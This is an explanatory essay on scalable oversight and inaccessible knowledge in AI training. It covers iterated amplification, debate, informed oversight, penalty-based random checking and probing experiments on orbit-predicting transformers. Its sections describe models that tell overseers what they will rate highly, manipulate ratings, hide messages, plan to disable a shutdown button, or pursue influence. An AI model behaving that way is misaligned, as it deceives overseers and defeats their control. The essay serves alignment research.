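# How much safety-relevant knowledge is beyond the reach of feasible oversight

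## What an overseer can check and what a model may know

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully evaluate on their own. The difficulty starts in training, where someone judges a model's outputs and the training process adjusts the model so that it earns better judgements. The *overseer* is the person, team or assisted system that does the judging. Every overseer has only a few minutes or hours per answer, a certain amount of computing power, some tools, and access to some of the records. *Feasible oversight* is the checking that fits within those limits.

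A model can pick up information in training that its overseer doesn't have. When researchers write that a model "knows" something, they usually mean that it represents the information internally and uses it to produce its outputs, whether or not it ever states it. They call this *latent knowledge*. Much of it is harmless, but some could concern the model's own plans, the security of the computers around it or the behaviour of other AI agents. How much of this safety-relevant knowledge lies beyond feasible oversight is an open question. The question grew out of iterated amplification, a training scheme proposed by the researcher Paul Christiano, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it also comes from him.

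### Training on judgements

Training needs a signal that distinguishes good outputs from bad ones. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. In the game of Go, a short program can determine who won. A person has to judge whether a car is driving well, because no program can. Other tasks are "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. A single person can neither do these tasks nor take in enough information to judge someone else's attempt. Waiting for results can sometimes provide the signal in principle, but for the design of a city's transit system, each new data point would arrive after a ten-year delay.

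People can judge tasks they couldn't do themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot with an unfamiliar body doing a backflip. A person might have no idea how to steer it through the move and still recognise a good one. The paper compares this to the difference in computer science between problems whose answers are easy to compute (the class P) and problems whose answers are easy to check (the class NP). But judgment also fails when an answer has a flaw too subtle for the person to notice.

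If a true answer and a false answer look the same to the overseer, they get the same score, and training on those scores can't teach the model to prefer the true one. If the false answer looks slightly better, training pushes the model towards it, and longer training pushes it further. Christiano and colleagues describe a system that maximises the satisfaction users report. Reported satisfaction may track real benefit quite well at first, but a capable system could learn to manipulate people into giving high ratings. Because human time is expensive, developers often train a second model to predict the overseer's scores, but that model also misses what the overseer misses.

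### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification is an attempt to make the overseer stronger as the model gets stronger. It starts with a human H and a model X. H breaks a hard question into sub-questions, puts each one to a copy of X, and combines the replies into an answer. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for this team of one human and several copies. X then trains to produce the team's answer in a single step. Copies of the improved X replace the old ones, so the team can handle slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

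In one of their test problems, 64 numbered boxes each hold a slip of paper with a box number on it, and no number appears twice. Suppose the task is to start at box 5, follow the slips for 20 steps, and say which box comes last. At the start of training X answers at random, so H can only answer questions of two or three steps, by opening the boxes. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer questions of four to seven steps by splitting them in half, and once X has learned those, questions of eight to fifteen. When the 20-step question comes up, H asks X where ten steps from box 5 lead. If X replies box 41, H asks where ten steps from box 41 lead, and X's second reply, say box 17, is the final answer. X trains on the pair "20 steps from box 5: box 17" without having to reproduce the route. The model may well end up solving such problems quite differently from H's halving.

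In the experiments, a hand-written program stood in for H, and another model learned to imitate the program so that the program had to answer fewer queries. X learned all five toy tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers, but used roughly twice the computation per question. For the box-following task the program supplied about 7,000 decisions, whereas direct training on these tasks took tens of millions of correct examples. The paper acknowledges that none of this shows whether people can split up messy real questions. Its reason for optimism is that the splitting needn't be efficient. Even if ten copies of X working together do only 10% better than one copy, X can still learn from their better answers.

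*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* explains that the game-playing program AlphaGo Zero works in a similar way. It learns to predict the moves that its own slow, 1,600-step search will choose, and the search relies on those predictions, so each improves the other. But the rules of Go determine who won, while iterated amplification has no such outside score. Its only standard is how H splits questions and combines replies. In the box example, facts about the world enter at the bottom, when H opens a box and sees the real slip. A fact that H doesn't already have, and that no chain of sub-questions reaches, never enters the training signal.

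### HCH, debate and informed oversight

HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "Humans Consulting HCH", is the usual idealisation of what the scheme would produce if it worked perfectly. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano, under the username paulfchristiano (2018), imagines a man named Hugh with a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on down a tree. Beth Barnes, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), described HCH as one model of a good answer, namely what a human would say with more thought and more resources. Readers of the original post asked how the recursion ever stops. It stops if each Hugh answers what he can and hands down only smaller pieces, rather than passing the question on unchanged. Christiano conceded that without such a rule HCH has no unique definition.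 He also guessed that ten levels, with ten queries and a day's thought per person (more than a billion person-days in total), might be roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, but added that most people were less optimistic.

Debate addresses the same problem by setting two AI systems against each other. In the version that Irving and colleagues propose, both systems see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements until a human judge picks the winner, in a zero-sum game. In one example, the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bob is ahead because Bali sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that the debaters thought decisive, not every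 consideration about both places. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues call empirical. If the debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only carry out quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

Debate can't create evidence, however. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals it. Results with real judges are mixed so far. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028), but weaker AI models looked much less promising as judges.

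Informed oversight is the problem of making the overseer know everything the agent knows about how good an action is. The wiki entry *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) shows that an overseer can lack this knowledge even when it is cleverer than the agent. It gives two examples in which a strong overseer, B, scores the outputs of a weaker agent, A. In the first, A solves a Sudoku puzzle and hands over part of the solution. B can also solve Sudokus, but may find a different solution, and then can't tell whether A's fragment belongs to any complete one. In the second, B wants pictures of cats with no secret messages hidden in them, but can't distinguish a clean picture from one with a message, so both get the same reward. A reply beneath Arbital's copy of the entry points out that in the Sudoku case A can show its full solution, and B can reward it for doing so. The cat pictures differ because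 revealing a hidden message proves that it is there, but there is no short proof that a picture is clean.

One remedy is for B to examine how A arrived at its output as well as the output itself, which requires B to understand some of A's internal workings. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a version of amplification in which the human-plus-model team supplies the answers for the model to imitate and also inspects the model at intervals during training. Christiano uses the term "ascription universality" for the full ideal, in which a question-answerer is at least as well informed as any computation it might oversee.

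### Accessible information

In 2020 Christiano roughly defined the information an overseer can get at, which he called *accessible*. A fact can qualify in two ways.

The first is direct checking. A model predicts what a woman called Alice will say next, and the overseer compares the prediction with what she says. Nobody can make that comparison for a claim about what Alice is thinking. Repeated randomised trials can also test a claim about what Alice would do under some condition, but only if someone can create that condition. Christiano accepts that some facts are much harder to test than others, but to keep the definition simple, he counts a fact as checkable if the overseer could test it even once during training.

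The second is *transfer*. A developer trains a model on questions the overseer can check, and the simplest model that gets those right also answers some unchecked questions correctly. For example, if the questions are about the next minute, hour or day, the simplest successful model might be an accurate simulation of the physics, which might also predict next month or next year. Christiano calls this sort of transfer dicey and doesn't claim to know whether it would hold over long periods. He is more doubtful about transfer to questions about Alice's thoughts. A model might predict her words using a detailed internal picture of her mind, but nothing in its training would lead it to describe that picture in terms a person could follow. Describing it would take extra machinery, a "last mile" between having the information and reporting it.

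Accessible information is then the smallest set closed under these two mechanisms. The set starts with what the overseer can check outright, and transfer adds to it. Some of the new facts make further checks possible, those checks may support further transfer, and the process continues until it adds nothing more. Without the word "smallest", two claims would count as accessible even if an overseer could verify each only by assuming the other, with no independent support for either. Whatever a model knows outside the set is *inaccessible*.

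Most of Christiano's candidate examples pair something a person can observe with an underlying fact they can't see directly. A person can read a bank statement without knowing how much money they really have, or see what is on a screen without knowing whether someone has compromised the computer. Other examples pair how senators vote with the alliances among them, whether a machine breaks down tomorrow with the hidden damage in one of its parts, and whether an argument is convincing with whether it is correct.

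### The instrumental policy

If the model has a detailed picture of Alice's mind, an obvious response is to train it to answer questions about her mind. Christiano's reply uses three imaginary models.

The first model, M, reports only accessible facts. It predicts what Alice will say but doesn't report whether she is happy. The second, M*, has all of M's machinery plus a part that translates its internal representation into words, so it reports whether Alice is happy as accurately as that representation allows. M* is the model we want, but it must be more complicated than M. If the simplest model that predicted Alice's words also described her thoughts, her thoughts would be accessible by transfer and the problem would not arise.

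M and M* are easy to tell apart because M gives no coherent account of Alice's feelings. The trainer can write a scoring rule, L(x, y), that sets the penalty for giving answer y to question x. It penalizes incorrect answers wherever someone can check, and implausible or inconsistent answers everywhere else. M does badly under this rule, while M* does well.

Unfortunately, a third model, which Christiano calls BAD, also does well. BAD outputs whichever answer will receive the lowest penalty. When asked whether Alice is happy, it gives the reply that the person asking would find most believable. This is the *instrumental policy*. It gives true answers wherever the trainer can check, since false ones would be penalized there, and elsewhere it gives whatever the trainer will rate best. BAD needs no translation machinery. The trainer computes and observes the penalty, so predicting it only requires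 answering questions about accessible facts, which M can already do.

Training compares models by their penalties, and by construction BAD does at least as well as M* on every question, so L(x, BAD(x)) ≤ L(x, M*(x)). This holds exactly only if BAD predicts the penalties perfectly, but a model that understands people and its own training process should come close. Suppose there are 1,000 training questions and the trainer can check 900 of them. On those 900, both models give the truth and get the same score. On the other 100, the trainer has no *ground truth*, meaning a correct answer known independently of the model, and can only judge how the reply sounds. If the truth sounds fine all 100 times, M* and BAD tie, and the trainer can't use the scores to choose between them. If the truth sounds wrong five times, M* is penalized on those five and BAD isn't. More data of the same kind won't help,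 because BAD will do at least as well as M* on those questions too.

A true explanation sometimes sounds wrong. *Introduction to inaccessible information*, a later explainer, gives the example of a model that predicts Bob will refuse ice cream. The model bases its prediction on the fact that Bob refuses ice cream every third day and today is one of those days. A trainer may well prefer the explanation that Bob refuses ice cream in cold weather and today is cold. Rewarding that explanation trains the model to give it instead of the true one.

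When the two models score equally well, the outcome depends on what kind of model the training process tends to find, and this may also favor BAD. A preference for short, simple models is useful in machine learning generally, and BAD may be much simpler than M* because it adds only one substitution to M, while M* adds all the machinery needed to put foreign concepts into words. The same two models appear in later work as the human simulator (BAD) and the direct translator (M*).

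Christiano called his argument informal and thought there was a reasonable chance of finding a way through one of its gaps. Consistency checks and long answers complicate the argument, though a model good enough at predicting the checks can plan for them. A weak model that doesn't understand the scoring rule will make a poor BAD, but he disliked relying on a capable model's ignorance of its own situation. The strongest consideration in favour of M* is that it may need less computation. BAD has to work out what is true and then what to say, whereas a model that reports the truth can skip the second step, so a training process that favoured less computation over short descriptions might be more likely to produce an honest model. He could not see how to use this, because giving up the preference for simple models would probably make the systems less capable than their competitors.

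## The 2020 argument: where the line runs and which facts lie beyond it

Knowledge that a model never reports can be harmless. *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) argued that it becomes a safety problem when people care about the facts, knowing them gives a competitive advantage, and some AI systems can use them in plans to gain influence.

Christiano expects models to learn inaccessible facts because they help in predicting accessible ones. Physicists, for example, inferred the electron from the behaviour of much larger objects, and often the only reason to trust such a theory is that its predictions have come true so far. Scientific theories don't worry him much because they are usually extremely simple, but intuitions worry him more. A programmer may feel sure that some code will be hard to maintain, with no evidence except a long record of similar hunches that turned out right.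 A trained model could contain many such intuitions, including some that no person understands, and its overseer would see only that it predicts well.

### Strategy-stealing

The three conditions rest on an idea that Christiano calls *strategy-stealing*. If an AI system can compete effectively for its own ends, perhaps people can use AI to compete just as effectively for theirs. For any plan A that an AI could follow to bring about some arbitrary outcome, the question is whether there is a matching plan A* that gets people what they want over the long term without putting them at a disadvantage in the short term. For example, A might be a plan to make as many paperclips as possible (the field's stock example of a pointless goal) that begins with acquiring money, computers and allies. A* might involve acquiring the same things but leaving people in control of them. If most people built systems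 that followed plans like A*, systems following plans like A wouldn't outcompete them.

But somebody has to recognise A* among the other plans. If an overseer can learn that A leads to paperclips but not that A* leads to human flourishing, then training can produce a system that finds A but can't reliably produce one that finds A*. People would then have to stop anyone from acting on facts like the first, or find a way to learn facts like the second.

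If people cared only about accessible facts, the problem wouldn't come up. Someone who cared only about living as long as possible, and who had an AI that could correctly report life expectancy, could ask which actions lead to the longest life and take them. Christiano thinks most of what people value depends on facts that are harder to access. They want others to be happy, and looking happy on camera isn't enough. They care about events that are far away or far in the future. They want society to reach the correct moral conclusions, rather than merely believe that it has. He is also sceptical of using one measurable quantity as a proxy for all of this, because if much of the world is out of sight, whoever controls the hidden part can manipulate the measurements.

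One fallback is for an AI to help people gather resources, stay safe and keep their options open, so that they could decide later what to do with their position. This avoids judging the distant future, but it still requires knowing which of two plans would leave people in a better position next year. Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by A/B test, trying two versions of something and keeping the one that scores better on an easily checked metric. He expects it to use up everything it can't measure. Its code would become unmaintainable, its customers would lose patience, its research would stall and regulators would turn against it. He worries that people who choose plans by easily checked metrics would lose to superhuman competitors just as quickly.

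The same difficulty applies even to a fact as basic as how much money a company has. Its managers can check the bank statement, but they care about who controls the account and what would happen if they tried to spend from it. Rivals can make this worse by offering a deal with a visible gain and a hidden harm, such as a leak of critical information or a quarrel with an important ally.

The A/B company is a caricature, because real managers also read the code and ask customers why they left. How badly people would do depends on how much important information stays hidden after these ordinary checks, and the thought experiment can't measure that. One possible way out that Christiano lists is that models might never build up important inaccessible knowledge. People may be able to justify most interesting conclusions by explicit deduction, or the available proxies may be good enough. He was "pretty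 skeptical" of this over the long term but unsure how bad the problem would get and how early.

Christiano had earlier favoured building AI that gains flexible influence on its users' behalf, guided by what they would want if they thought carefully. A reader of the post asked what had become of this fallback, and whether those preferences were themselves inaccessible. Christiano agreed that they might be, because they depend on "how good is this situation actually?" The answer depends on which technologies are valuable, what the political situation is, and whether someone is manipulating the user or the user's surroundings. In his view, an aligned AI has failed to be competitive if an unaligned AI sees that some resource is valuable and the aligned one doesn't, or can't connect the resource to what its users want. He added that he had not become more pessimistic, and that he was trying to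 pin down the hard cases for iterated amplification, which he suspected would be hard for other approaches too.

### Why danger needs less than flourishing

Without the third condition, people would only miss an opportunity. The danger comes from systems that use inaccessible facts to pursue long-term goals that conflict with human flourishing. Christiano describes how this could happen if developers train a system on its total reward over the next 50 minutes and it learns to pursue total reward over the next 50 years. Nearly any goal on that scale is easier to achieve with more money and influence. The learned goal could also be less closely related to the training reward. In unfamiliar circumstances, a system that can already plan over long periods may pursue whatever quantity is natural in its own internal representation.

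For people to flourish, how well things are really going for them has to be accessible, whereas a system can be dangerous if any long-term goal that rewards accumulating influence is accessible. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 possible long-term goals, each with an independent 1% chance of being accessible. The goal people care about then has a 1% chance of being accessible, while the chance that at least one of the 1,000 is accessible is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. Real goals wouldn't be independent, and a goal does no harm until somebody builds a system that pursues it. Christiano left open whether anyone would build one, on purpose or by accident, and how bad the result would be.

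A reviewer of the post described another way danger could arise, even without competition between developers. Part of a system might have aims of its own, and that part would effectively have access to information the overseer lacks.

Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, was less sure about the asymmetry. He often thinks of alignment as approximating what a person would say after thinking for a long time. This assumes a kind of transfer, in which human reasoning still works when it continues for much longer than usual. If AI systems inherit this property, facts about flourishing may be about as reachable as facts about paperclips, and the remaining risk is that a system applies its reasoning to the wrong goal. The overseer would then need to know which goal the system is applying its reasoning to. *Introduction to inaccessible information* points out that assessing a model's alignment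 generally means extracting its latent information, which may also be inaccessible.

### A check that almost never succeeds

The argument so far treats facts as either accessible or not, in line with Christiano's rule that one possible test during training is enough to make a fact accessible. But he also calls checking "a graded notion", and the choice between the two readings affects how much knowledge counts as out of reach. If checking is a matter of degree, the overseer can learn a little more with every extra hour or tool, whereas a threshold would leave some facts hidden no matter how much time or how many tools the overseer had.

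A proposal for informed oversight lets us work out where each reading holds. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, starts from Jeremy Bentham's 1789 rule that a punishment has to grow as it becomes less certain. The overseer finds a method that detects a forbidden act with some nonzero probability, however small, and sets a penalty inversely proportional to that probability. In one example, a system writes a critical essay using the books in a library, and the overseer wants to prevent plagiarism but has time to look at only a small fraction of the books. The overseer can detect copying only by opening the book it came from, so they pick books at random and punish any copying they find very heavily.

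Suppose the library has 10,000 books and the overseer opens one at random for each essay, so the chance of detecting a copied essay is p = 1/10,000. An honest essay scores 0, and a copied one scores 1 because it reads better. If the penalty for detected copying is F, a copied essay scores 1 − pF on average, or 1 − F/10,000, which is negative for any F above 10,000. With F = 20,000, the average is −1. In theory, a large enough penalty can therefore deter plagiarism even if the overseer misses 9,999 of every 10,000 copied essays.

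If the system copied from a book that isn't in the library, then p = 0 and copying earns 1 − 0 × F = 1, so no penalty can deter it. As far as incentives go, a sharp line at a detection probability of exactly zero separates copying that penalties can deter from copying they can't.

That line is less clear in training, because a model usually learns from the rewards it actually receives. A model that always copies is caught on average about once in 10,000 essays and is rewarded for copying in the rest. There is a 37% chance that none of 10,000 copied essays is detected, and the overseer would need about 30,000 to be 95% sure of detecting at least one. Even then, one detection isn't enough to estimate the average score accurately. The scores are nearly all +1, with a very rare −19,999, so their standard deviation is about 200. The average of n scores is typically off by about 200/√n, so it takes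 40,000 essays to reduce the error to 1 point, which is the size of the effect itself.

A better-equipped overseer who could open 100 different books per essay would detect copying one time in 100. A penalty of 200 would then give the same average loss of 1 point, and the typical error would fall to 1 point after about 400 essays. The total reading is the same, about 40,000 books, but the model gets a usable signal after a hundredth as many essays. In a training run of 1,000 essays, the first overseer has about a 10% chance of opening the right book at least once, and the second is almost certain to. Christiano's threshold moves with the overseer's budget in the same way if it depends on whether a test can be expected to succeed at least once during the run.

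Saunders gets around the slow learning by assuming that the model correctly understands the new reward rule. Such a model would avoid copying even if it had never been caught. A capable model might meet this assumption, but a weak one probably wouldn't. The scheme also avoids relying on a model's ignorance, which Christiano disliked. It relies instead on a random choice of books that is hidden from the model, and he was willing to rely on hidden randomness.

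Enormous penalties also magnify the overseer's mistakes. If the overseer wrongly accuses honest essays as often as it catches copied ones, honest and copied essays both lose 2 points on average, and copying again scores 1 point higher. Saunders mentions a related danger in having an overseer try random pieces of advice about how a model might be deceiving it. Most would be garbage, but some could convince the overseer that every safe action is forbidden.

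Side effects arise even when the overseer makes no mistakes. A model that hasn't had time to read the whole library can't be certain that its essay doesn't resemble some book in it. It may then write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because so many people have written about Shakespeare, even if the Shakespeare essay would be more valuable. It also has a reason to prefer actions that would be hard to detect if they turned out to be forbidden. Saunders proposes adjusting each act's penalty to its chance of detection, so that the model weighs only how likely the act is to be forbidden. He concedes that it is unrealistic to assume the overseer knows this chance, though a lower bound would remove some of the excess caution.

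When the overseer wants to know a model's plans, the counterpart of the copied book is a trace of the plan inside the model. Saunders suggests examining a few places in the record of the model's memory. He also suggests switching the model off at a random moment and checking whether it was planning to disconnect its shutdown button or hide information. This works only if the model starts out safe and transparent and the overseer can detect any attempt to become otherwise. If a plan leaves no recognisable trace, the overseer is again looking for a book that the library doesn't have, and it may not know whether there is anything to find. If p = 0, 10,000 searches will always find nothing, but they will also find nothing more than a third of the time if p is 1/10,000.

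### Correct answers that nobody can confirm

A fact can count as accessible through either direct checking or transfer. Transfer drew the most technical objection on the forum. A commenter pointed out that the simplest model that answers the checkable questions correctly could be following the instrumental policy, in which case its answers to the unchecked questions could be false or misleading. This raises the question of why those answers should count as accessible.

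Christiano replied that only correct transfer counts. Training might produce a model that says Neptune weighs 100 kg, but that doesn't make the weight of Neptune accessible. The weight is accessible if the model goes on to report it correctly, or at least gives answers that are real evidence about it. He then offered a version that he described as more formal but less correct. Treat each question as a function f that takes a possible world and returns the answer in that world, so that f(real world) is the true answer. An encoding R turns each question into an input for the model. Training looks for the simplest function that maps R(f) to f(real world) for every accessible question f. A new question f* is accessible by transfer if there is some input r* that this same function maps to f*(real world). For instance, f* might be next year's rainfall in a city. If the simplest function that gives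 the right answers for days and weeks also returns next year's true figure for some input, next year's rainfall is accessible. (*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* works through a similar case with a model that predicts the positions of planets.)

The commenter accepted the definition but doubted that it helped, because it doesn't require the overseer to know that the transfer is correct. Correct and incorrect transfer look the same from outside, so without an independent guarantee the overseer has to treat everything that comes by transfer as suspect. The one consequence the commenter saw was that if many developers simply hope that transfer works, those whose values happen to transfer will have an advantage, and human values are probably less likely to transfer than most AI systems' values.

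I think this objection is right about oversight even though the definition survives it.

An overseer needs some reason to believe a reported fact before acting on it, but a fact can meet Christiano's definition even when the overseer has no reason to believe it.

Christiano listed some possible sources of evidence about whether a model says something because it is true or because it will earn a high reward. The two seem sharply different, so if weak models start out straightforward, an overseer might use the model from each point in training to check its successor for a sudden change. He found most approaches of this kind brittle. Even a crude understanding of a model's internal workings might help to tell the two apart, though he knew of no concrete proposal. He also considered asking two models that can't communicate to agree on a story, in the hope that the truth would be the easiest story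 to agree on, but he thought this particular scheme unlikely to work.

Another commenter suggested creating the ground truth. The trainer first chooses a hidden fact y, then constructs a situation x from it and shows x to the model M. A second model learns to recover y from M's response. Neuroscientists do something similar when they train a model to infer what an animal is seeing from its brain activity. The commenter hoped that, with a broad enough range of (x, y) pairs, the second model could extract almost anything M believes. But a trainer can only construct hidden facts of kinds that people know how to construct. For other kinds, the method again relies on transfer.

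### Questions without a unique answer

In the cases so far, the hidden fact has had a definite value. One commenter distinguished information that is merely hard to reach from information that is inaccessible because the question has no unique answer. If it is impossible to tell what Alice is thinking, the commenter argued, the most likely explanation is that "what Alice is thinking" is an abstraction that fits reality badly. An AI should then look for a relevant and helpful description of Alice, since there is no single correct one.

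This also weakens the hope that honesty might need less computation than the instrumental policy. Another participant pointed out that a model instructed to respond honestly must still choose which true statements to make, how precise to be, and what context and caveats to include. To choose well, it has to work out what would be useful to the person asking, which is similar to working out what that person wants to hear. The participant guessed that the honest model would usually still be faster, because it has fewer statements to choose from, but didn't think this was clear.

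The objection applies to some of Christiano's examples much more than to others. The question of whether Alice is happy may have no precise answer, in which case more money or better tools can't give an overseer one. They could help with the question of whether an intruder has copied a particular file, which usually has a precise answer even if nobody can find it out.

### A proxy for resources and the price of safety

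An overseer that can't measure how well things are going may still be able to measure something closely related. A commenter proposed *average optimal value*, which is roughly how well a person could achieve a goal if they pursued it as well as possible, averaged over many goals. Someone in a good position to paint houses blue is probably also in a good position to pursue what they actually value. A system that raised this average would be giving people resources without having to know what they wanted them for.

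The commenter admitted that average optimal value is inaccessible too, though less so than a person's true moral values. It depends on how well someone would do at goals they will never pursue, which nobody can observe directly. Another participant agreed that a way to measure it would be progress, but thought it left out people's need to be safe and to think without interference, since a general ability to achieve goals guarantees neither.

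The reviewer who had raised the danger of unaligned parts doubted that reaching inaccessible facts would be enough to make aligned systems competitive. A system whose goal is to make paperclips can use everything it knows to reason directly about paperclips. A system trained by amplification to imitate human judgement has to reason about human goals through what a person would come up with after a certain amount of thought, which makes it perform worse. The reviewer expected an inherent trade-off, with any method for unlocking hidden knowledge creating either a new vulnerability or a further disadvantage. The reviewer instead proposed securing a period in which aligned superhuman systems exist and no unaligned system of comparable importance does, and using it to build defences.

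Neither the review nor the original post proves its case about this trade-off. In a separate forum discussion, one participant granted that safety in the ordinary sense requires some sacrifice, but pointed out that the failure at issue, a system ending up in control of a significant share of all resources, is much more specific. It is less obvious that preventing that failure has to require a large sacrifice.

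Some people may also not want others to have access to everything a model knows. One commenter would gladly have a model that predicts when he needs medical supplies, but would much prefer that nobody could query it for his thoughts. A method that made every model's knowledge accessible would take that privacy away, so the people it was meant to protect might resist it even if it worked.

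## A model that predicts the planets

The 2020 argument assumes that a model can know things its overseer has no way to check. A natural reply is that the model learned what it knows by predicting observations, which people can make too. Training would not have rewarded knowledge that never changed the model's predictions, and if the knowledge did change some of them, an overseer can compare those predictions with what happens. For instance, knowing about hidden damage in a machine part is useful to a model because damaged machines break down sooner, and anyone can see a breakdown.

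A stronger version lets the overseer ignore the model's theory altogether. People who want to know where Mars will be next month need only the right position, so they don't have to understand or agree with the model's account of why planets move. If two accounts have exactly the same observable consequences, picking the wrong one can't lead to a wrong prediction.

Planets are a favourable case for this reply, because we can observe their positions on schedule and nobody can fake them. Testing a prediction is also easy, since it takes only a night at a telescope.

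### A law that nobody can score

In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Alex Flint imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. Astronomers there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts positions many days ahead. They also want to know why the planets move as they do. Flint presumes that the network has in some sense discovered Newton's laws, because they are the most compact way to predict positions far into the future. But nobody can read the laws off the network's millions or billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

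The astronomers could train the network to explain its predictions in words. To do that they need to score its explanations, but they don't have Newton's laws to compare them with. They can reward explanations for being short and plausible, but then they are training the instrumental policy. An explanation in which crystal spheres carry the planets around might well score higher than one in which the sun pulls on them across empty space.

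The astronomers can partly get around this if an explanation is precise enough to calculate with. They can give it to someone who has never seen the network and ask them to predict next month's positions from it. Newton's law would pass this test, unlike a vague story about spheres. But any other rule that gives the same positions would pass too, and passing doesn't show that the network uses the rule. One commenter on Flint's post thought this missing link between the description and the network's workings was the bigger problem. Another doubted that the network must have found Newton's laws, since ancient people could predict the positions of the stars without them.

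### The orbit experiment

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried something close to Flint's example. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the coordinates of the planets and their sun at intervals of a week or six months, which gave them 20 billion tokens of training data. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to predict the next entry in each sequence.

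The model's predictions for solar systems it hadn't seen before had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect. For predictions one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumes each planet stays where it is.

The researchers then tested whether the transformer had learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation. The law gives the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a sun of mass m₂ at distance r as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where G is a constant. A model that already relied on this law should need only a few examples to learn to report forces. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer (trained it further) on the true forces at 1% of the points on our own solar system's orbits. It predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

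Next, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. They used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find what law its answers followed. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. As a control, they gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities and ran the same search on its answers. The search recovered Newton's law all five times. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer behaves as if it has a collection of rules of thumb rather than one universal law.

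They also ran a smaller test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model saw a planet's path and 10 of its 450 force values, with no hint that the values were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, even though all three had trained on large amounts of text about physics. The newer models that have since replaced them might do better.

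Force is a slightly odd thing to test for, however, because a planet's mass cancels out of its own motion. Its acceleration is F/m₁ = Gm₂/r², so doubling the planet's mass doubles the force on it but leaves its orbit the same. The simulations also ignored the planets' pull on one another. The positions therefore contained almost no information about a planet's mass, and a model could predict them perfectly without keeping track of it.

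Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by rescaling the forces within each system in the first test and including two true force values from every test system in the second. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the masses do affect the motion, and the search still found a wrong formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ. So the missing masses probably don't explain the whole failure, but they do show that a quantity can be part of the true law without being needed for good predictions.

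### Two follow-ups

The transformer may have learned the law, and the test may have damaged the evidence. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment without changing the network. They trained only a *linear probe*, which estimates a quantity from a weighted sum of the network's internal activations. On unfamiliar orbits, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. When they fine-tuned the whole network, as Vafa and colleagues had, the correlation was 0.05.

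Their explanation is that the fine-tuning data contained suns of only one mass, so the extra training overwrote much of what the network had stored about speed and distance. A formula fitted to the probe's estimates included a 1/r² term and a leftover term with no obvious meaning. Fine-tuning can also mislead in the opposite direction, by teaching the network the answer instead of revealing what it had already learned. For example, on simulations of a supernova, where the networks predicted badly, the probe found almost nothing, but fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71.

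Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the original model. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate which symbols stood for neighbouring places, and it never built an accurate map of space. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the model was given. A model given 100 past positions encoded the shape of each orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). A model given only two encoded the forces better (about 0.999) than the shape (about 0.9). The first model resembles the work of Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, and the second resembles that of Newton, who explained them decades later.

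The ellipse-fitting model also made better predictions, because its method handled noise better. This counts against Flint's presumption that a good predictor must have learned Newton's laws. Every orbit in these simulations was an ellipse, so a model trained only to predict orbits didn't need to learn the laws that produce them.

Neither follow-up would help Flint's astronomers much. Both teams needed the true forces to train their probes, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher has to know in advance what to look for. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. Vafa and colleagues point out that several quantities may be recoverable from the same activations, and the forces were partly recoverable even from the ellipse-fitting model. These researchers knew Newton's law, had access to every weight and could simulate as many orbits as they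 liked, yet they disagreed about what the transformer had learned, though not about how well it predicted.

### Several theories, one set of observations

Philosophers call this problem *underdetermination*, meaning that the available evidence may not settle what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination* (2009) gives the example of someone who has spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They can't have bought six oranges, but they could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. More evidence can settle the matter. If we also know that they bought seven pieces of fruit, they must have bought three oranges and four apples.

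In other cases no further evidence would help. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen described versions of Newton's theory that differ only in how fast the whole solar system moves through absolute space, which no measurement could reveal. Acuña argues in *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence* that such examples are harmless. I think that is mostly right for an overseer, because a plan would work equally well whichever version it was based on. The exception is when people care about the hidden fact for its own sake, as they may about Alice's happiness.

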